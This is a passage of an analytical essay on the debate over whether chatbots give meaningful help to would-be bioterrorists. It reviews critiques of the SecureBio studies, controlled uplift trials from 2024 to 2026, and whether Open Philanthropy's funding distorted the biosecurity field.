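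1a3orn answered that most questions a beginner asks in a laboratory are harmless in themselves, and that the closed models sold by AI companies would answer them too, so restricting open-weight models would not stop an attacker from getting tutoring. This is a good argument against the restrictions, but a weaker one against the prediction that tutoring will help attackers. If it does help them, closed models may also be a problem, though their owners can at least monitor users and block some requests.

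The SecureBio researchers had proposed a milder measure than a ban, which was to make developers liable for catastrophes that followed from releasing a model's weights and have them insure against those catastrophes. The insurance would be cheap if good tests showed that the model was safe. 1a3orn thought this would still amount to a ban, and that the same rule would have prevented almost all open-source software if governments had applied it to ordinary software in 1995.

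A co-author of the policy paper also agreed in part, writing that the essay had "valid criticism" of the quality of the literature on biological risk and of how strongly the paper had put its case. But the co-author rejected 1a3orn's claim that AI policy experts had praised the paper as good and thoughtful, because the people 1a3orn had quoted were the paper's own co-authors saying they were pleased to have contributed.

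### What other commenters disputed

Several people on LessWrong thought 1a3orn had misdescribed the paper. The commenter elifland pointed out that it did not recommend banning current open-weight models. In a footnote, the paper said it was not claiming that existing models were too risky, and it made no predictions about the next generation. It claimed only that developers should assess the risks and be willing to hold a model back.

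1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. But the paper did not treat that difference consistently either. Elsewhere it said it was "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks. 1a3orn also wrote that the footnote, taken literally, made the paper's central claim close to a tautology, since nobody favours releasing a model whose risks outweigh its benefits.

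Other replies concerned the funder, Open Philanthropy. A commenter who had worked for a year and a half at a research organisation it supported could recall only one case in which the funder had proposed the topic, a project on safety standards that came from Holden Karnofsky. This is evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy ordered the biosecurity studies, but it is less informative about how Open Philanthropy chose which organisations to support.

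James Smith pointed to a counterexample, a paper funded by Open Philanthropy that reached conclusions close to 1a3orn's. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argued that the hardest part of making a new agent capable of global catastrophe is finding out whether it would spread in the real world. That takes slow and expensive testing, which neither biotechnology nor AI makes much easier. Only a well-resourced group that meant to do harm could carry out that testing, so Montague wanted governments to put less effort into restricting access to biological tools and more into intelligence gathering. In the acknowledgements, Montague thanked Open Philanthropy for its grants and Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose group produced the SecureBio studies, for "numerous stimulating and cordial disagreements".

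1a3orn had very probably cited the same paper, as an example of good news that effective altruists were strangely ignoring. Both commenters have a point. Open Philanthropy did pay for work that weakened the case for restricting models, which counts against the theory that it was funding research to get a particular conclusion. But the policy authors 1a3orn examined relied on other work. Montague's argument is also theoretical and mainly concerns new agents, whereas the second SecureBio study was about recreating a known one.

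### The linkpost on the EA Forum

*Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (freedomandutility, 2023) brought the essay to the EA Forum on 2 November 2023. The post endorsed two of the essay's claims: that academic research had not shown strong evidence that existing models increased the risk of bioterrorism, and that policy papers were overconfident and cited work that did not support them. The post did not mention Open Philanthropy.

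The commenter denyeverywhere thought this left out the most important part. 1a3orn had accused the movement's main funder of either overseeing research badly or deliberately producing propaganda, and in either case it would not deserve effective altruists' support. Denyeverywhere was unsure whether the accusation was right, but wrote that it wasn't appropriate "to just pass over it in silence". None of the other comments addressed the accusation.

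They discussed the evidence instead. Ulrik Horn was puzzled that people were downvoting the post. Horn thought it might have been fair to make strong statements early on to draw attention to a risk, but that effective altruists should go back and check them as they gained influence over policy. Leong was willing to accept temporary regulation based on the flawed study while researchers designed better studies. When Leong made the same argument on LessWrong, 1a3orn replied that regulations seldom turn out to be temporary.

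### Berger's defence

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave Politico a more general defence. He said that data on unprecedented catastrophes are inherently limited, and he is right. The Global Terrorism Database records about 210,000 attacks in 50 years. Only 36 of them used biological weapons, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. Such figures can show that small biological attacks are rare and usually fail, but they are little help in estimating the chance of one that kills millions, especially once chatbots can teach virology. Nobody should expect a funder to wait for several such disasters before paying for research on them, so it has to rely partly on theory, expert judgement and evidence from related cases.

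But the evidence missing from the SecureBio studies could have been gathered. Whether a student with a chatbot can write a better plan than a student with a search engine can be tested now, and a few more participants would have helped to answer it. Scarce data also can't excuse a policy paper for dropping the caveats of the work it cites, or researchers for withholding evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, which needs a separate defence. Scarcity should make people less confident in both directions, so Berger's point doesn't support telling a senator that catastrophe is likely.

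### What the controlled trials found

Better studies were already under way when 1a3orn's essay appeared. Daniel Greene told readers of freedomandutility's post that RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, were writing up a comparison of teams with and without chatbots.

RAND published its results in January 2024. Small teams playing attackers had up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others could also use one of two chatbots. Experts graded the plans and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. RAND had received Open Philanthropy's biosecurity gift the previous May, but the study's design allowed for a result that went against its funder's concern, and it produced one. However, the main comparison had only about a dozen teams, too few to rule out a modest effect. The chatbots also had their safeguards in place,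 so effective altruists soon objected that the study revealed little about open-weight models.

OpenAI published a larger trial in the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists' version lacked the usual safeguards. Biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer a small effect because it was testing its own product, but the trial's design could have shown a large effect.

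For most of 2024, the best public evidence supported 1a3orn's position. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a December 2024 review in which researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and several AI companies concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. By April 2025, OpenAI had reversed its assessment and was warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

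In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which small groups spent up to two days planning how to obtain a biological weapon. Groups with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those that also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent. Anthropic both paid for the trial and interpreted it. The high score fitted the warning it had given in 2023, but a low score would have suited it commercially, because the result contributed to its decision to release the model under stricter and more expensive protections. The trial came just under two years after that warning, so the forecast of growing uplift was roughly right, at least for written plans.

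Two trials published in early 2026 point to different conclusions. In one, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The chatbot group also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. SecureBio's earlier studies had lacked this kind of comparison. The result could have contradicted its prediction, but gave it considerable support.

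In the other trial, held in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt harmless tasks resembling those involved in making a virus. It had registered its main measure in advance, which made a disappointing result hard to hide. Of the novices with chatbots, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The chatbot group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

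These results now count against 1a3orn on the substitution test, because chatbots give novices much more help than a search engine does with work on paper or on a screen. They support 1a3orn more on the blocker test, because novices with a capable chatbot as a tutor still mostly failed at laboratory work. But the models in the laboratory trial were well over a year old by the end of 2026, and a trial of novices can't show how much a chatbot would help someone who already has laboratory skills.

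These trials also did not cover the newest way of using the technology. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expected people to soon send their biology questions to AI agents, which would run a set of specialised biological design programs and explain the results in plain language. Most of those programs are open source and have no safeguards.

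## Whether one funder bent the biosecurity field

Researchers can correct a flawed study by running a better one, as they did with the bioweapons experiments. A distorted field is harder to correct because every study in it may be sound. If 20 researchers work on hospital infections and eight of them switch to engineered pandemics because a donor offers generous grants, the study of hospital infections loses 40 per cent of its people without anyone deciding that it should.

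Anyone who accuses Open Philanthropy of bending biosecurity has to show that its money moved researchers away from more important work. The grants would not have distorted the field if they had attracted eight newcomers and left the original 20 where they were. If researchers had been neglecting engineered pandemics, the move would have corrected a mistake.

### Lentzos's warning

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, made the accusation in 2019, four years before Politico. She asked in an article whether "splashy philanthropy" would lead the field to focus on the wrong risks. Biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, reckless research and deliberate attacks, and Lentzos considered global catastrophes among the least likely of these. But she wrote that Open Philanthropy's money was "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity".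 She also objected that the funder was not accountable to any government and had gained influence faster than scholars could study its effects.

The EA Forum member who shared the article had talked to biosecurity researchers and come to believe that one funder could strongly influence what a field works on. The researchers were excited to have a major new funder but wary of how suddenly it had changed which work was easiest to get funded. Open Philanthropy had brought new people into the field and moved some established researchers to global catastrophic biological risks, meaning those large enough to do lasting damage to civilisation. The researchers thought these risks deserved attention but shouldn't overwhelm everything else. The member withheld further details so that people would keep speaking freely. This evidence is second-hand, but it came from someone sympathetic to the movement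 and suggests that the funding did influence what people worked on.

A commenter who advised philanthropists professionally, and admitted that this biased them, replied that every funding source pushes research in some direction. Governments, for instance, tend to neglect future generations and people in other countries. The commenter also thought it inconsistent to call researchers both highly talented and easily swayed by a rich donor. But talented researchers whose salaries depend on grants still have to apply for the grants that are available.

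Another commenter suggested surveying leading biosecurity researchers about how the money had changed their field. That survey would have been more useful than anything either side has produced since. The member who started the discussion had asked whether Open Philanthropy should pay for an outside analysis of its influence. Open Philanthropy later paid for an estimate of who funds biosecurity, but the estimate measured spending, not how researchers had changed their plans.

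Several readers asked why Lentzos thought a catastrophe so unlikely. According to a commenter's summary of her views, terrorists have neither the skill nor the motivation to use powerful biological weapons, and talking about them might distract from the danger posed by states. Her accusation depends on this estimate of the risk. She was not singling out effective altruists, since *Ignore Bill Gates* (Lentzos, 2017) had already criticised another philanthropist for drawing attention to bioterrorism.

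Effective altruists start from a different estimate of the risk. 80,000 Hours, the movement's main careers organisation, argues in *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* that existing work "often overlooks risks of this magnitude". Ruhl, in *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, tells donors that governments and traditional philanthropists disproportionately neglect the worst threats. Ruhl works on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team, so the guide is hardly independent support. If 80,000 Hours and Ruhl are right about the risk, Open Philanthropy was correcting a field already distorted by its neglect of the worst threats.

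### Testimony from researchers

Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, gave the most specific account of pressure. She had recently worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has received large grants from Open Philanthropy. In Bordelon's December 2023 article, reposted elsewhere as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, she said that her superiors there repeatedly pressed researchers to focus on global catastrophic biological risks, even if this meant ignoring other topics. She said they did this explicitly to secure future grants.

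The Center's spokesperson answered that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016. The spokesperson added that the Center did not direct its work towards existential threats and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to do so. But Connell had complained about catastrophic risks, a much broader category. Good Ventures' *CHS — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)* describes a grant of $19.5 million over three years, partly for work on "global catastrophic risks posed by pathogens". The Center had good reason to please a funder that was giving it $6.5 million a year. But the grant also covered global health security and other parts of the Center's mission, so it did not require the staff to abandon other subjects.

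Nobody has published an email or a rejected proposal that would settle the matter. Connell spoke under her own name and had direct experience of the Center, which makes her account more credible than an anonymous one. But she also called effective altruism a cult and said its members tended to go by three initials, so she was not neutral. The Center may also be right that its interest came before the funding, but a donor's money can still lead an institution to give a long-standing interest more weight.

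Bordelon interviewed more than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers, several of whom spoke anonymously. One wanted to avoid losing funding, and two feared retaliation from EA-linked groups that funded their organisations. Their testimony is good evidence that some researchers were afraid. But none of them described Open Philanthropy withdrawing or refusing a grant because of criticism, so the testimony is poor evidence that it punished critics.

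Fear of a funder can distort a field even if the fear is mistaken, because researchers who expect punishment will keep quiet. Signs of this fear also appear outside Politico's reporting. In a later EA Forum discussion, a commenter passed on a private message from someone who did not feel comfortable criticising Open Philanthropy in public.

However, Luke Muehlhauser's point that grantees often disagree applied to biosecurity as well as AI. Montague, for example, had used Open Philanthropy's money to argue for putting less effort into restricting biological tools. Alexander Berger told Politico that Open Philanthropy's focus on catastrophic risks was not "a dismissal of all other research", but a funder can still draw people away from research it respects.

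### The Helena grant

To notice a funder distorting a field, outsiders need to know why it chose its grants. A 2023 EA Forum thread, posted months before Politico's articles, was a test of how much Open Philanthropy would tell them. It concerned a $500,000 grant made in November 2022 to Helena, a Los Angeles organisation whose projects ranged from work on the electricity grid to buying protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The grant was much too small to distort a field, but the published description included little about its purpose.

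The questioner worked in global health for an organisation Open Philanthropy had funded, and said that Open Philanthropy had once turned them down for a job. They could find no record of Helena working on health security. They also pointed to old press reports that prominent people Helena named as supporters at its launch had then denied any involvement. They asked what the money was for, why Helena was the best recipient, whether anyone involved had a personal connection, and whether Open Philanthropy would publish its investigation.

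The head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme replied himself. He said he had checked Helena's claims with references, considered similar concerns, and decided on a "hits-based bet", meaning a grant that will probably achieve little but might achieve a great deal. He also said that Open Philanthropy had a lower bar for grants at the time, that he had spoken to Helena by phone three times and exchanged some emails, and that he had no conflict of interest. He did not say what Helena would do with the money or why it might succeed. One reader thought the reply could be shortened to "I did due diligence" without losing much.

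Moskovitz asked which foundations were more open than Open Philanthropy, and said that no others had forums devoted to tearing their grants apart. He had a point about other foundations, which seldom give public reasons for individual grants. He then apologised for his "snarky language" and said that the criticisms added value. He also suggested that the grant might be worthwhile if it led to millions of dollars in new funding for existential risks, though he said he had no inside information that this was the aim. If it was, publishing the reason might have made that funding less likely.

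Moskovitz then asked whether people would accept being told that there were good reasons not to give more details. A commenter proposed letting a few independent people read the reasons in confidence and report whether they found the grant and the secrecy reasonable. Moskovitz agreed that the proposal was reasonable but did not promise to follow it. Six months later, another commenter wrote that Helena's recent work had "basically fully" justified the grant, but did not describe the work.

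This reticence was consistent with published policy. Open Philanthropy had written in depth about most of its grants until September 2016, when it stopped doing so by default. It said it sometimes wrote very little because writing takes up staff time and because a grantee may be uncomfortable with what the funder wants to publish. It also wanted to be able to stay silent about an awkward grant without the silence "standing out as extremely unusual". These reasons are sensible for a grantmaker, but they mean that outsiders cannot tell whether a short description reflects a serious doubt or only a lack of time.

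### Dangerous information

Biosecurity researchers have a stronger reason for secrecy than other grantees because their work can involve information hazards. An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm, such as a detailed account of how to make a particular virus more dangerous. An expert who knows of one may be right both to worry and to say nothing. Outsiders then have to trust the expert's judgement without being able to tell whether the private reason is sound.

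This defence covers less than it may seem to. 1a3orn had complained that SecureBio's experiments lacked a control group, and researchers can publish how two groups scored without publishing the groups' plans, as RAND and OpenAI both did. Explaining what an organisation like Helena will do with $500,000 doesn't require describing a pathogen either. Secrecy is easier to justify for recipes and specific weaknesses in defences than for a funder's priorities.

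One EA Forum post described how secrecy had narrowed effective altruists' own biosecurity work. It said that Open Philanthropy's staff effectively controlled who could enter this community and were even more cautious about dangerous information than other experts. According to the post, the staff were also too busy to explain their reasoning to newcomers, who deferred to them and concentrated on a few approved ideas. A researcher quoted in the post called these ideas a "gospel" and was tired of being asked whether they would work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light.

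The author used protective equipment to show why this matters for policy. Buying powered respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, before storage. The respirators last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year. A finance ministry would want to know which diseases justified the expense and how well the respirators would work against them. If the advocates feel unable to answer, the ministry may reasonably refuse, and other biosecurity experts may suspect them of arguing from belief. A mentor quoted in the post said this was already causing a backlash.

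The author suggested three remedies:

- a manual explaining what is too dangerous to share
- a hotline that newcomers could contact when unsure
- a secure online forum with controlled membership

They would all help people inside the community talk to one another but would not give a sceptic like Lentzos a way to check its claims. The confidential panel proposed in the Helena thread would do more, if the funder did not choose all its members.

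In reply, the head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, another funder close to the movement, wrote that dangerous information was only one cause of the secrecy. Others included lack of time, concern about public relations and the wish to stay on good terms with possible donors. The grantmaker wrote that these seemed easier to overcome, and that people could safely be more open about matters such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons. This admission, from someone in a position to know, suggests that much of what outsiders couldn't see was hidden for ordinary institutional reasons.

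### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the risk estimates behind these priorities. In his blog series "Exaggerating the risks", which began in 2022, he argues that effective altruists have put the chance of existential catastrophe, including from engineered pandemics, much higher than their evidence supports. If he is right, a funder that moved researchers towards work on such catastrophes had overrated the problem.

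However, Thorstad's argument is mainly about extinction and comparable disasters, and a pandemic can be terrible without coming close to that. Coefficient Giving notes that COVID-19 caused tens of millions of excess deaths and was far from the worst case. An EA Forum commenter, replying to a different sceptic, pointed out that an attacker could infect much of the world by releasing a small amount of a contagious pathogen. Someone could accept his argument about extinction and still want to spend a lot on preventing engineered pandemics.

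But Thorstad's argument still matters for how much to spend. For people who count all future generations, preventing extinction is worth an enormous amount, which can justify prioritizing an improbable disaster over common diseases. Without that premise, funders have to compare engineered pandemics with tuberculosis and hospital infections by the number of lives a grant is likely to save. A commenter on a later Forum post wanted Open Philanthropy to make this sort of comparison, using public health researchers' usual measures of healthy life.

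### Who pays for biosecurity

The best estimate of Open Philanthropy's share of biosecurity giving comes from *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a 2024 study whose author spent about 40 hours on it under contract to Open Philanthropy. Foundations were giving roughly $1 billion a year to biosecurity in a broad sense, with a plausible range of $500 million to $2 billion. The Wellcome Trust gave about $370 million, the Gates Foundation about $330 million and Open Philanthropy about $30 million. All EA funders together supplied around 4 per cent. In reply to a reader's question, the author thought that EA funders supplied more than 80 per cent of philanthropic money aimed specifically at global catastrophic biological risks.

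The smaller share makes it very unlikely that Open Philanthropy bent biosecurity as a whole, most of which consists of work such as vaccine development and disease surveillance. The larger share supports a narrower version of Lentzos's claim. There are few experts on biological weapons and pandemic policy, and vaccine grants do not usually fund them. Outside the movement, the author found work on catastrophic biological risks mainly at policy institutions such as the Johns Hopkins Center, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. As far as the author could tell, all of them had taken Open Philanthropy's money. NTI received $1.9 million specifically to expand its work on these risks. The Commission produced its most relevant work around the time it was receiving a series of grants, which is consistent with Open Philanthropy either steering the Commission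 or backing plans it already had.

The 80 per cent figure also partly reflects who uses the label. Much of the Wellcome Trust's vaccine research would help in a global catastrophe without being described that way, and the author called any attempt to draw a firm boundary a "doomed project". The figure also leaves out governments, which probably pay for most work on these risks. Some of Open Philanthropy's grants, meanwhile, would be useful in ordinary outbreaks. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists $1 million for an influenza drug and $427,900 for antivirals against henipaviruses, a group of viruses that spread to people from animals.

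Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, reports more than 140 biosecurity grants but does not say what share of the field's funding it currently provides. Its latest priorities are narrower than the field's. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* invited applications by May 2026 for work on preventing engineered threats and responding to them if prevention fails.

Researchers who fall out with Coefficient Giving can now apply to several newer funders, some of them very large. Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four areas, one of which was preventing engineered pandemics. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the British government was putting £100 million into a new laboratory, and that the two companies would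 contribute up to £200 million in credits and access to their models.

But they have less choice of subject, because the new money is also going largely to dangers from advanced technology. Some of the people are also the same. Almeida (2026) noted in *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants for Health, AI Safety* that one of the foundation's two new programme leaders, Jacob Trefethen, came from Coefficient Giving. AI companies have a much more direct financial interest in findings about their models than Open Philanthropy ever had.

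The Hewlett Foundation's smaller grant may do more to widen the debate. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, University of Virginia researchers will use the grant to examine how closely AI systems' scores on biology tests track what they can do in a real laboratory. The results could support or weaken the warnings about AI and biological weapons.
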